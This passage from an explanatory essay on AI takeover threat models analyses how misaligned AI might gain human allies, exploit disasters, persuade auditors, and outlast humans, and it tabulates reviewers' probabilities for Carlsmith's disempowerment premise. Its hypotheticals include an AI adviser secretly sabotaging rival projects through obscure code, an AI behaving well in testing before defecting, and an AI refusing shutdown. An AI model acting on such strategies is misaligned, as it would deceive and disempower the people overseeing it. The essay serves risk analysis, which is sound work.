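Economic pressure probably affects the most people. Sotala's 2016 blog post *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* explains how it could build up as companies automate. Specialised systems often need a major redesign for each new task, so the work left to people increasingly requires flexibility. That makes a general AI more valuable and gives companies a stronger reason to hand control to it.

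The other motives might lead only a few people to release an AI, and those people may have little power to add to its side. But they could still give it the freedom to act, which it also needs. People's ethical convictions may also be open to manipulation. Carlsmith notes that a system seeking deployment would have a reason to appeal to moral concerns about its treatment whether or not they were justified, though he expects that some would be.

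People can also lose control without releasing an AI. Sotala describes an AI that officially only advises a company, but its advice has never been wrong, so no employee wants to risk their job by ignoring it. In one of his scenarios, Google follows such an adviser on products and strategy and grows too powerful for society to stop. The adviser also writes code that people find hard to understand, and this code secretly sabotages other AI projects until Google dominates the world.

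Sotala classifies this as a case of decisive strategic advantage. The company's managers, employees and money helped the AI reach that position. Human allies therefore make it possible for an AI to gain a decisive advantage that it could not have gained by itself, but they do not make that advantage unnecessary.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo makes the best-known historical argument for this route in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts. He argues that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if the force is divided, knows little about the region, and has only slightly better technology and strategy. He infers that a takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people sometimes think.

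| Commander | Own soldiers | Opponents | Local allies | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 on landing, about 1,000 at the final assault | 80,000–300,000 Aztec warriors at the final assault | 80,000–200,000 warriors at the final assault | Smallpox during the war |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 on arrival | The Inca empire, larger than the Aztec one | Some Inca generals and a puppet ruler | An epidemic before he arrived |
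| Afonso, Indian Ocean, to 1513 | Usually about 1,000 | Wealthy states that sometimes had more cannons | Local allies in several conflicts | No significant role |

Macmillan's history textbook *Spanish Conquest in the New World* puts Cortés's first force at 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, while Kokotajlo puts it at about 500 men and 13 horses. Either figure is tiny compared with the population of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, which was more than 200,000.

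By the final assault, though, the two armies were of similar size, and Spaniards made up only about 1% of Cortés's side. Most of his soldiers came from peoples who resented Aztec rule. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, Pizarro ambushed and captured the Inca emperor, Atahualpa, even though he had an army of about forty thousand nearby. Pizarro then used divisions among the Inca to form alliances. Afonso, a Portuguese commander, planned to capture important ports, not whole empires.

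By the logic of the numerical example, Cortés's allies, who had many more soldiers, should have controlled Mexico after the victory. Instead, the Spaniards broke their treaties and came to rule them. Conquering Peru took longer. Manco Inca, the puppet ruler, launched a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and Spain did not gain complete control until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. These cases show that a small partner can end up ruling a much larger one, but disease and settlers from Europe may have made that possible. Kokotajlo himself suggests that disease might have helped the Spaniards turn on their allies, and he thinks it later kept local people from competing with the arriving settlers.

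Disease is also the main objection to the analogy. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* holds that smallpox helped Cortés take Tenochtitlán as much as military resources and strategy did. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, that it arrived after he had first fled the city, and that he still had to defeat a huge army to return. He adds that disease had little to do with Afonso's success. This last point only partly helps his case, because holding a chain of ports, as Afonso did, takes much less power than ruling the people inland.

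Experience may matter more for the comparison with AI. Kokotajlo thinks the invaders won partly through better diplomacy and strategy, which they had learned in earlier conquests. The Spaniards had taken the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century building forts along the African coast. No AI would have experience of taking over the world. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might substitute for experience, but his examples are not evidence on this point, because he does not claim the invaders were more intelligent.

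Unlike Cortés, who reached the Aztecs with his own ships and weapons, an AI would start out on computers that people own, where they could inspect it or switch it off. People have also often discussed the possibility that an AI might betray them. Even people facing a stronger outsider can learn in time. After Western warships arrived in the 1850s, Japan modernised its army and economy and kept its independence.

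One reader of the essay asked why small groups do not take over more countries today, and suggested that leading nations might punish any attempt. Kokotajlo says he is not a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI. The cases do undermine the claim that a conqueror must begin with more power than everyone it conquers, but they don't show how often small forces succeed at conquest.

### Seizures of power led by people

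People might also lead a seizure of power with the help of AI. The Forethought report *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI systems that outperform top human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. The researchers think the most likely leaders of a coup using such systems are heads of state, military officials and the heads of the most advanced AI projects, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

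As in the gradual accounts, AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to cooperate, so a would-be dictator would need fewer human allies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three dangers: institutional leaders could have an AI workforce loyal only to them, AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people could have exclusive access to AI capabilities useful in a coup. Human allies also reduce the strength that an AI needs to take over.

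Carlsmith's argument excludes cases in which AI empowers the wrong people, because its premises concern misaligned systems. If a general orders an AI to seize the capital, and it does so and keeps obeying him, nearly everyone may lose their power permanently, but the AI has done what its user wanted. This would be misuse, and a system that is better aligned, in the sense of more obedient, might make it easier.

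The same coup would fall within the argument if the AI had encouraged the general because it expected to rule through him, or if it had obeyed him for ten years and then taken control for itself. Secret loyalties are harder to classify. If an engineer secretly trains a company's AI to serve him, he intends its behaviour but the company does not, so a definition based on the designers' intentions gives no clear answer.

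Even a coup with an obedient AI could make a later AI takeover easier. Afterwards, AI systems would run much of the army and government, and many of the people who could have resisted them would have lost their positions. A misaligned system would only have to deceive or outlast one small ruling group, which could not easily check its work without help from other AI. But a system that handed power to the coup's leader when it could have kept it would have given some evidence that it is loyal. That evidence would be weak if the system could expect a better opportunity later, because a disloyal system might also cooperate while it waited, as it might in testing.

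The risk that a dictator uses obedient AI to seize power should therefore not raise an estimate of the probability that *misaligned* AI disempowers humanity, except through the chance that such a coup later leads to a takeover by the AI itself. An estimate of how likely ordinary people are to lose their power by any route should include the whole risk of such coups.

### Experiments on AI persuasion

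Of the ways an AI system could gain human allies, persuasion has the best experimental evidence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments. In 18,978 typed conversations, 6,923 people talked with a human or an AI without being told which. The researchers released the work in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey.

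In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on a British policy issue from 0 to 100, discussed it, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured the change in agreement against a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced, in points | AI's additional change, in points |
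|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for another eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which was not statistically significant, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

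The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Across the conditions, persuaders who made more factual claims changed people's minds more. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

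The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. In the policy experiments, after a median of ten months, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

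An AI's political ally would have to do much more than these participants did. The ally might risk losing a job or going to prison, and might have to keep supporting the AI for years while hearing arguments from friends and opponents. The participants were paid volunteers who chatted with strangers about policy, gave away at most £1, and never had to decide whether to give an AI power. A lasting shift of about two points on a 100-point scale is very far from the 35% of human power in the numerical example.

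However, an AI looking for allies could focus on a few influential people who were already sympathetic and talk to them every day, without needing to persuade the average person. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test repeated conversations, and they call for future work on whether these sustain or strengthen the persuasive effects. They also mention that a misaligned system could try to persuade its auditors. An auditor who approved a dangerous system might help it more than thousands of mildly sympathetic voters, possibly without meaning to take its side.

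### Defections, rivals and other AI systems

In the numerical example, each unit of power that changes sides changes the gap between them by two units. If 40% of human power supports the AI systems, their side leads by 70 to 60. If allies holding a quarter of that power then join the opposition, the AI side trails by 60 to 70. Some of the groups that joined Cortés later abandoned him, and people who had joined an AI for money or political advantage could do the same once they saw it outgrowing them.

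Potential allies might also foresee this and refuse to join. An AI could promise to share power after the victory, but once it no longer needed its allies, they would have no way to make it keep its word. The history of Mexico gives the AI a precedent for such an alliance, but it also gives potential allies a reason to refuse. This problem is smaller if the allies can see no other way of avoiding defeat, or if they expect to control the AI themselves. It disappears if they don't know they are in an alliance, as with employees who follow the advice of the company's AI.

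Opponents may also unite. The 35% threshold already assumes that everyone outside the alliance fights on the same side, so disunity among them would lower it. The conquest of Mexico shows that opponents don't always unite, because many local peoples saw the Aztecs as the more immediate enemy. Unity probably depends largely on whether people can see what the AI is doing. An AI that openly claimed power might bring rival countries together, while a war between two countries, both advised by AI, could look like any other war until it ended.

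Other AI systems could support the human side. If 10 of the 30 units of AI power did so, the remaining 20 would need the support of 45% of human power instead of 35%. But if safer systems are also less capable, as Carlsmith fears, those 10 units might count for only five in a conflict, and the threshold would be 42.5%. The calculation also assumes that AI systems on the human side would stay there, even if misaligned systems offered them a better deal.

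## Advantage over a weakened humanity

An AI that could not overpower humanity at full strength might be able to after a disaster. It would be no more capable than before, but it would face weaker defences, broken supply chains and governments struggling to work together. The strength needed for a takeover therefore depends on humanity's condition at the time.

### A lower bar than world domination

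In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the book chapter that his 2018 post summarises, Sotala (2019) considers a decisive advantage an unnecessarily strict test. His example is an AI whose attack wipes out all or much of humanity and destroys the AI too. The AI never dominates anyone, but hardly anyone would deny that this was a catastrophe. He instead uses the weaker condition of a major strategic advantage, which is enough strength to put the world at risk of a catastrophe with at least ten million deaths.

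Ten million deaths would be about one in every 800 people alive today. Each world war killed more than that, and humanity recovered from both. So an AI could have a major strategic advantage and still be far from able to disempower humanity permanently.

Sotala also argues that an AI with only the crucial capabilities needed for a takeover would be just as dangerous as a superintelligence. He concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and expects there are others. He uses the same argument to answer critics who dismiss superintelligence because intelligence is not a single quantity.

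The level at which such a capability becomes dangerous depends on the world's defences, so one reader of Sotala's post concluded that making civilisation less vulnerable in general would also reduce the risk from AI. Another reader asked whether some safeguards might fail against a superintelligence but work against a "dumb" AI with a few dangerous skills. Sotala thought so, but found it hard to say which ones.

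A survivable disaster could also lead to an unsurvivable one. Sotala uses the term "global turbulence," borrowed from a 2017 paper by Bostrom and colleagues, for the turmoil that might make a second AI failure worse than the first. During such turmoil, existing institutions are challenged, and coordination and long-term planning become harder.

Sotala gives no probabilities, but hypothetical ones show how this could matter. Suppose an out-of-control AI has a 2% chance of defeating every attempt to contain it in normal times and a 10% chance during global turbulence. If there is a 30% chance that the world is turbulent when the AI gets out of control, its overall chance is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10%, or 4.4%, more than double the chance in normal times. This assumes that a disaster makes people worse at containing AI. If it made them more careful, the risk could fall instead.

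### How a shock changes the balance

The earlier numerical example gave humanity 100 units of power and AI systems 30. Suppose that a shock destroys a share s of human power. The AI systems would probably lose something too, since they rely on many of the same power stations and factories. If they lose a share ks of their power, they are the stronger party when

30(1 − ks) > 100(1 − s)

which means that

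s > 70 / (100 − 30k)

The number k measures how hard the shock hits AI systems compared with people.

| k | Effect on the AI systems | Loss of human power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | They lose nothing | 70% |
| 0.5 | They lose half as large a share as people do | About 82% |
| 0.8 | They lose four-fifths as large a share | About 92% |
| 1 | They lose the same share | No loss is enough |

When k is 1, humans remain more than three times as strong as the AI systems however much power both sides lose. When k is greater than 1, the shock increases humans' relative advantage. With k = 2, for example, a shock that halved human power would leave the AI systems with none.

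Even when k is 0, people must lose 70% of their power. No war or epidemic in recorded history has killed 70% of the world's population. But a disaster can reduce human power much more than it reduces the population, because power also depends on organisation. Suppose a shock destroys 20% of human power and disrupts governments and communications so badly that people can coordinate only 35% of the rest. They can then use 28 units, which is less than the AI systems' 30. The AI systems would benefit only if they stayed organised themselves.

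A shock could also reduce how much human support AI systems need. Before the shock, they need the support of 35% of human power. If the shock halves human power and leaves the AI systems untouched, they need only 20% of what is left. If the AI systems lose a quarter of their own power (k = 0.5), they need 27.5%, and if they lose half (k = 1), they need 35%, as before.

Human weakness helps AI systems most when they are already close to matching humanity, because a smaller shock then lets them catch up. If they start with 80 units, a 20% loss of human power is enough when k is 0, and a 33% loss when k is 0.5.

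The value of k depends on the type of disaster. A disease that kills people does not directly harm machines, while a long power cut stops computers before it kills most people. Carlsmith notes that AI systems may be able to survive in conditions that people cannot, but also that people designed the world's infrastructure mainly for human use.

### Where the weakness could come from

The shock might have nothing to do with AI. A war between human governments or a natural pandemic could leave people much weaker, and a misaligned system that had been hiding its aims might then act on them. This requires the least of the AI, because it does not have to cause the disaster. But the disaster has to happen while AI systems are in a position to exploit it. For example, if a large enough shock has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and the period in which AI systems could exploit one lasts 30 years,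 the chance that they get the opportunity is about 3%.

Damage from earlier AI failures or misuse would be less of a coincidence, because dangerous AI systems would already exist when it occurred. Maas and his co-authors (2023), in a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, describe how the growing use of AI in defence could create new points of technical failure and operator error, change how countries see the military balance, and make a conflict more likely to escalate into a global catastrophe. This could happen without any AI system seeking power. A criminal or a government could do similar damage by deliberately misusing AI that did what it was told. A different, misaligned system could then benefit from the disorder.

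The smallpox epidemic in Mexico resembles this second source of weakness more than an unrelated shock. Europeans brought the disease but did not plan the epidemic, and it weakened the Aztecs far more than it weakened the Spaniards. The value of k was close to 0 for the Spaniards but much higher for their local allies, who also caught smallpox.

Damage done by some AI systems could also lead others to strike, as Carlsmith points out. In the earlier calculation, a system with good prospects of cooperation valued cooperating at 60 out of 100, so it needed a chance of success above 60% to strike. Suppose its chance is 40%, so it cooperates. Then an attack by another system disrupts society. The first system's chance of success rises to 50%, and the value of cooperation falls to 45 because a damaged economy has less to offer. Striking is now the better option for the first system, although its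 goals and abilities have not changed.

Finally, an AI might weaken humanity on purpose. It could then choose a kind of harm that spared the machines it depended on, which would make k small. But an AI that can destroy most of humanity's power and then rule the survivors already has advantages sufficient for world domination. That meets Bostrom's definition of a decisive advantage, even if the AI needs two steps to use it.

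Deliberate harm weakens the classical premise in only two kinds of case. In the first, an AI can wreck civilisation but cannot control what is left, as in Sotala's example of an AI that dies in its own attack. In the second, several AI systems each do part of the damage, and none of them could have weakened humanity enough alone.

### RAND's four requirements

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers at RAND, an American think tank, considered, among other questions, whether AI systems could outlast a disaster. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. The team tried to disprove this by examining nuclear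 war, engineered disease and the deliberate heating of the planet. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. They could not rule out extinction through disease, although an AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They considered extreme heating a true extinction threat but were unsure how AI would contribute to it. They concluded that extinction was not plausible in any of the three scenarios unless a person or an AI was trying to cause it.

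The team decided that an AI would need four things, and that it would fail if any of them was missing:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems needed to carry it out
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they would help it and not discover its plans
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

The last requirement is closely related to k. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that, for the disease scenario, the researchers wrote that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI currently depends on would "almost certainly shut down". If so, a disaster that killed most people today would soon disable AI systems too, and k would be at least 1 in the long run.

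Disempowering humanity would require less than causing its extinction. An AI that wanted to control people would not need the objective of killing them, and it could keep some of them to maintain its hardware. But it would still need to control physical systems, avoid being stopped, and either maintain the hardware itself or be sure that people would keep doing so.

### How long AI will need people

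Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, has tried to define the point at which AI would no longer need people. In *Self-sufficient AI*, a post for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) calls an AI population "self-sufficient" if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would have to repair power stations, mine raw materials, make new chips and build the robots that did this work. It would probably also have to discover new science as resources ran out.

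Cotra thinks AI systems would need to become self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would destroy themselves as well. But she also thinks they might take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for important physical work.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Lee disagree widely about when a self-sufficient AI population might exist. Cotra thinks one might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen.

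Lee's main reason is that robots take longer to become useful than people expect. Six years before the debate, he wrote about small delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not common. He thinks humanoid robots lack the dexterity of human hands and would be too expensive to repair. Cotra believes the main obstacle is the robots' intelligence rather than their bodies, and that AI could therefore remove it fairly quickly. She also thinks highly intelligent AI might invent tiny self-replicating machines that would make such robots unnecessary.

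They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks it could take decades to restart the world's chip factories if all their workers disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, because many workers know things about particular machines that no textbook covers. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial incentive to train AI to do this work, since AI developers already want more chips than the factories can make. She also expects future AI systems to be better at learning by trial and error.

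The disagreement matters less if AI systems need only a few people. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to measure the number and track how it changes. She asks whether a few thousand unskilled workers might one day be enough, wearing head cameras and taking instructions from AI through earpieces. Lee thinks something like this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but would still take far more than a few thousand people. Machines might do 99% of the work in a mine in Chile, for example, but someone would have to be there for the rest.

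If an AI needed only thousands or hundreds of people to keep it running, Cotra says, a small group who had joined it willingly or under threat could become very important. The AI would then have a much better chance of surviving a disaster that ruined the rest of society.

If 90% of the world's people died, about 800 million would survive, but they might not include enough workers even if the number needed is still in the tens of millions. Enough survivors would have to have the right skills, be in the right places, be willing to go to work, and have food and transport. A disaster severe enough to stop people from resisting an AI might also stop them from maintaining it. The more governments and supply chains broke down, the higher k would be.

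The value of k would also change over time. A data centre with its own power supply might keep running for a while after a pandemic, so k might be low at first, but it would rise as parts wore out and nobody replaced them. An AI that had gained an advantage over humanity would therefore have limited time to secure the supplies and labour it needed.

*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes one way AI systems' long-term dependence on humans could decline. AI systems might build an industry in space, run mainly by machines, which do not need Earth-like conditions. The industry could become self-sufficient in stages over decades or even centuries, and it would benefit from trade with Earth for most of that time. In the meantime, AI systems would have a reason to avoid catastrophes, because they would lose their suppliers, but this would not prevent accidental disasters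 or disasters caused by people.

### Whether people could recover

Even if a shock made AI systems the stronger party, their lead might not last. Suppose the shock cuts human power from 100 units to 25 and leaves AI power at 30. If human power then grows by 5% a year and AI power stays the same, people are stronger again during the fourth year. If AI power also grows by 5% a year, people never catch up. The AI systems therefore need to use their lead quickly or keep growing at least as fast as people recover.

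*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats the failure to recover as a separate step on the path to an existential catastrophe, one that needs its own evidence. Showing that AI could cause a huge disaster does not show that people could never recover from it. Recovery does not have to bring back today's institutions or technology, as long as people can still build a worthwhile future and have real influence over it. The paper adds that the same institutions and infrastructure may be needed both to control AI and to recover from a catastrophe, so a shock that damaged them would make both harder.

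Humanity may need very few people to survive. Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species, and that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive. But his team also warns that such a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. The risk of extinction could therefore be high even if enough people survived at first.

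The survivors' chances also depend on whether AI survives. If k is high, AI systems collapse along with human society, and people can rebuild without an opponent, though this may take centuries and may fail. If k is low, a functioning AI population might already control the best land, energy and machinery, and might resist attempts to take them back. Humanity could then be permanently disempowered even if billions of people were still alive.

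*Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) criticises RAND for concentrating on how hard it is to kill everyone. The Observatory argues that an AI could first take control, which requires far fewer deaths, and then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. It gives the example of the Netherlands, a country of nine million that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the population. One commenter replied that RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction.

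The example shows that people can lose control of their country without losing most of its population. But the Dutch surrendered to an invader that was already much stronger and had an army inside the country. The bombing persuaded them to stop fighting without first destroying 70% of Dutch power. An AI with 30 units of power against humanity's 100 would not be in the invader's position, unless people wrongly believed that it was.

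The German occupation also lasted only five years, because the Allies still had armies outside the Netherlands. If AI systems took control of the whole world, no such armies would remain to help people win it back.

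## The probabilities reviewers gave to the disempowerment premise

Most people who rebuilt the argument without a decisive advantage gave no probability for the step that replaces it. Carlsmith did, and his employer, Open Philanthropy, asked reviewers to give their own probabilities for his six premises. For the fifth, that misaligned power-seeking will add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans, their answers ranged from far below 1% to 95%.

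### The reviewers and their figures

Each reviewer read a draft of Carlsmith's report and answered a list of questions. Carlsmith then added replies to some of the reviews. Twelve reviewers let Open Philanthropy publish their answers, two of them anonymously. An academic economist who works on AI also reviewed the report but declined to make the review public in that form.

The twelve reviewers included Soares, Kokotajlo, Thorstad and Tarsney; the philosophers Ben Levinstein and David Wallace; the forecaster Eli Lifland; and Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher. Ben Garfinkel, who had already written about the arguments for AI risk, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who called himself less steeped in the debate, both answered in *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Aschenbrenner (2021) gave his views as of about July of that year. The anonymous reviewers were a software engineer on an AI research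 team and an academic computer scientist. Carlsmith added Lifland's review to the published set in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023.

Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for a probability for each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true, and then for an overall probability that all six would lead to existential catastrophe by 2070. It wanted only "a loose sense" of how likely the claims seemed, and suggested thinking in terms of bets. For example, someone who gives a claim less than 10% would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on 1 than win it if the claim comes true.

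In the table, "damage" is the fourth premise (with its threshold of about $1 trillion), "disempowerment" is the fifth, and "catastrophe" is the sixth. The middle column is the product of the damage and disempowerment figures.

| Reviewer | Damage | Disempowerment | Damage × disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares (quick figures) | 95% | 95% | 90% | 100% | Over 77% |
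| Software engineer | 10% | 90% | 9% | 70% | 2% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% | 95% | 30% |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% | No answer | 2% |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 40% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% | 90% | 12% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% | 98% | 0.00002% |
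| Computer scientist | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | Under 0.001% |
| Median without Soares | 65% | 50% | 20% | 85% | 2% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 26% | 95% | 5% |

The medians leave out Soares because his main estimate merged the last three premises into one, to which he gave 95%. He came up with separate figures only to check his total. Including them would raise the median for disempowerment from 50% to 57% and the median product from 20% to 30%. The computer scientist's extremely low probability for the catastrophe premise may be due to a misreading.

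### What the damage premise already grants

Each disempowerment figure is a reviewer's probability that, if misaligned systems have already caused something like $1 trillion of damage, their power-seeking will grow until nearly all humans have permanently lost power. A reviewer can think this very probable and still think the whole sequence unlikely if they expect people to prevent the damage.

The software engineer gave 90% to disempowerment but only 10% to damage, expecting warning shots and feedback from smaller failures to keep people out of serious trouble. Aschenbrenner gave 65% to damage and 20% to disempowerment. He wrote that his objections did not rule out a disaster on the scale of climate change, but that people would very probably stop the AI from taking over the world. The engineer's probability for disempowerment is four and a half times Aschenbrenner's, but multiplying each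 reviewer's two probabilities gives 9% for the engineer and 13% for Aschenbrenner. Both expect people to correct misaligned AI, the engineer before it does serious damage and Aschenbrenner before it takes over.

Carlsmith's position relative to the median also reverses. His 40% for disempowerment is below the reviewers' 50%, but his product for the damage and disempowerment premises is 26%, above their 20%. Whether his 40% looks cautious or bold therefore depends on how much the damage premise already assumes. A high probability of disempowerment given a very large failure is weak evidence of how hard control will be, because that condition excludes the futures in which people kept control easily.

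A low overall estimate can also mislead, because it may not reflect doubt about disempowerment. Wallace put the total at only 2%, but he gave 95% to damage and 75% to disempowerment. His total is low mainly because he thought there was only a 10% chance that people would be able to build the relevant systems by 2070. Thorstad's total was one in five million, and an earlier premise lowered it as much as disempowerment did. He gave 0.1% to the claim that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive.

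Garfinkel found it hard to judge damage and disempowerment separately. An accidental pandemic and a policy that slowed economic growth could each cost $1 trillion, but the pandemic would be much more alarming to someone worried about permanently losing control. He would have preferred to estimate disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that the wording was ambiguous, and added that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without doing any "damage", for example by building their own economy and expanding into space much faster than people could.

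### Reasons for low figures

Aschenbrenner expects a dangerous system to appear in a world full of other powerful systems and of people with reasons to stop it. He thinks of human society as a set of badly behaved agents that keep one another in check. One example is China, which he says has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, and probably seeks power. Another is Amazon, which is very powerful and has its own aims, but society more or less manages to steer it. He thinks people who say AI would be different because it would be much smarter are usually assuming that one system will suddenly outclass everyone else.

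He also thought specialised AI could protect computers from hacking, and armies could direct their own AI systems to fight a misaligned one. Because AI depends on computing hardware, a government could send the navy to stop shipments of chips or use missiles to destroy data centres. He thought society was, if anything, too afraid of new technology, and cited the decision to stop using the Johnson & Johnson Covid-19 vaccine over extremely rare side effects.

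Carlsmith replied with an example in which no single system controls the world. Several very powerful systems each try to maximise clicks on a different website. They might be evenly matched and keep one another in check, while people could no longer compete with any of them. Competition between AI systems protects people only if people stay competitive too, either by building aligned systems as capable as the misaligned ones or by using advantages such as better computer security and control of hardware. He thought the second approach would be a temporary fix at best if AI kept improving.

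Carlsmith was also less confident that cutting off an AI system's access to hardware would work. Training a system takes much more computing power than running it, so a system that already exists may need only a small share of the world's chips to be dangerous. It might buy or steal access to computers, or persuade people to provide it. Governments might not agree there was a problem, or might find acting too costly.

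Aschenbrenner thought a takeover would need either an extremely rapid rise by one system or years of simultaneous deception by many systems. He found the second implausible because rival armies would have to hand control to AI systems that all behaved well throughout testing and deployment, then all failed in a similar way. His 20% estimate therefore comes largely from the sceptics' view that catastrophe requires a decisive advantage or, as the main alternative, long deception.

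Thorstad doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent, and wanted a stronger positive case that AI systems would seek power at all. The computer scientist thought Carlsmith had neglected the links between misaligned AI and people's misuse of AI. Misuse might produce early warnings that prompt people to fix the technology before misaligned systems become dangerous.

### Reasons for high figures

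Kokotajlo expected AI soon, with a median date of 2030, and thought a lot of the optimism about it depended on hopes for warning shots. He saw many ways that a suitable warning shot might never come, and he doubted society would respond well if one did. He thought disempowerment was very likely once misaligned systems had done great damage.

Soares was equally pessimistic about the response. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he called Covid-19 a $10 trillion warning shot about pandemics. He predicted that governments would still not end gain-of-function research worldwide (experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous) or maintain the capacity to develop vaccines quickly. He argued that only a handful of academics defend that research, whereas large companies stand to make enormous amounts of money from AI. He added that people could easily explain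 away an AI failure by saying the system went wrong only because it was not smart enough.

Carlsmith found the example of gain-of-function research fairly compelling. As in his report, he gave nuclear power as a counterexample, since Chernobyl and Three Mile Island did far less harm than Covid-19 but drew a strong reaction. These precedents point in opposite directions, so they don't settle how people would react to an AI disaster.

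Nanda wanted a separate premise for warning shots, and a made-up example shows why that would help. Suppose two reviewers agree that disempowerment has a 20% chance of following a disaster that gives a clear warning and a 90% chance of following one that doesn't. If one thinks 60% of disasters would give a clear warning and the other thinks 90% would, they should put the disempowerment premise at 48% and 27% respectively. A reader couldn't tell from those two answers that the reviewers agree about how people respond to a warning.

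### What the reviewers took "disempowerment" to mean

Garfinkel gave the premise a 30% probability, but said he did not clearly understand the outcome he was predicting. He thought it would obviously count as disempowerment if AI killed everyone, or if a government made up entirely of AI imprisoned or persecuted humans. He was less sure about the world in Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where software copies of human minds dominate the economy. Carlsmith answered that he would tend to treat exact copies of human minds as human. He regarded it as an edge case if AI systems gained power through voluntary trade, but most people would not have wanted this outcome had they thought it through.

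Garfinkel also imagined an AI that looked after people's welfare but refused to let anyone shut it down. Carlsmith thought this would not count as the relevant kind of disempowerment if people could still direct large amounts of resources as they wished. Two reviewers could therefore expect the same future but give the premise different probabilities.

Garfinkel also asked whether different systems might remove human influence piece by piece over many years, or whether one disaster would change everything. Carlsmith gave most weight to two kinds of scenario. In one, some of the AI systems gain nearly all the power through something like a decisive strategic advantage. In the other, misaligned systems all over the world gain power in different ways, without a coordinated rebellion, over a fairly short period, perhaps less than five years. He thought slow, piecemeal disempowerment was possible,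 but was more optimistic that people would notice it and act together to prevent it.

Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment is therefore partly a probability of decisive advantage, even though the premise does not mention one. He did not say how large that part is. If half of the 40% came from scenarios with a decisive advantage, a reader who ruled them out should put the premise at 25% (20 of the remaining 80 percentage points), with the other numbers unchanged. Since Carlsmith discounts the slow version, his figure is poor evidence for gradual disempowerment over several decades.

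### Power that people hand over

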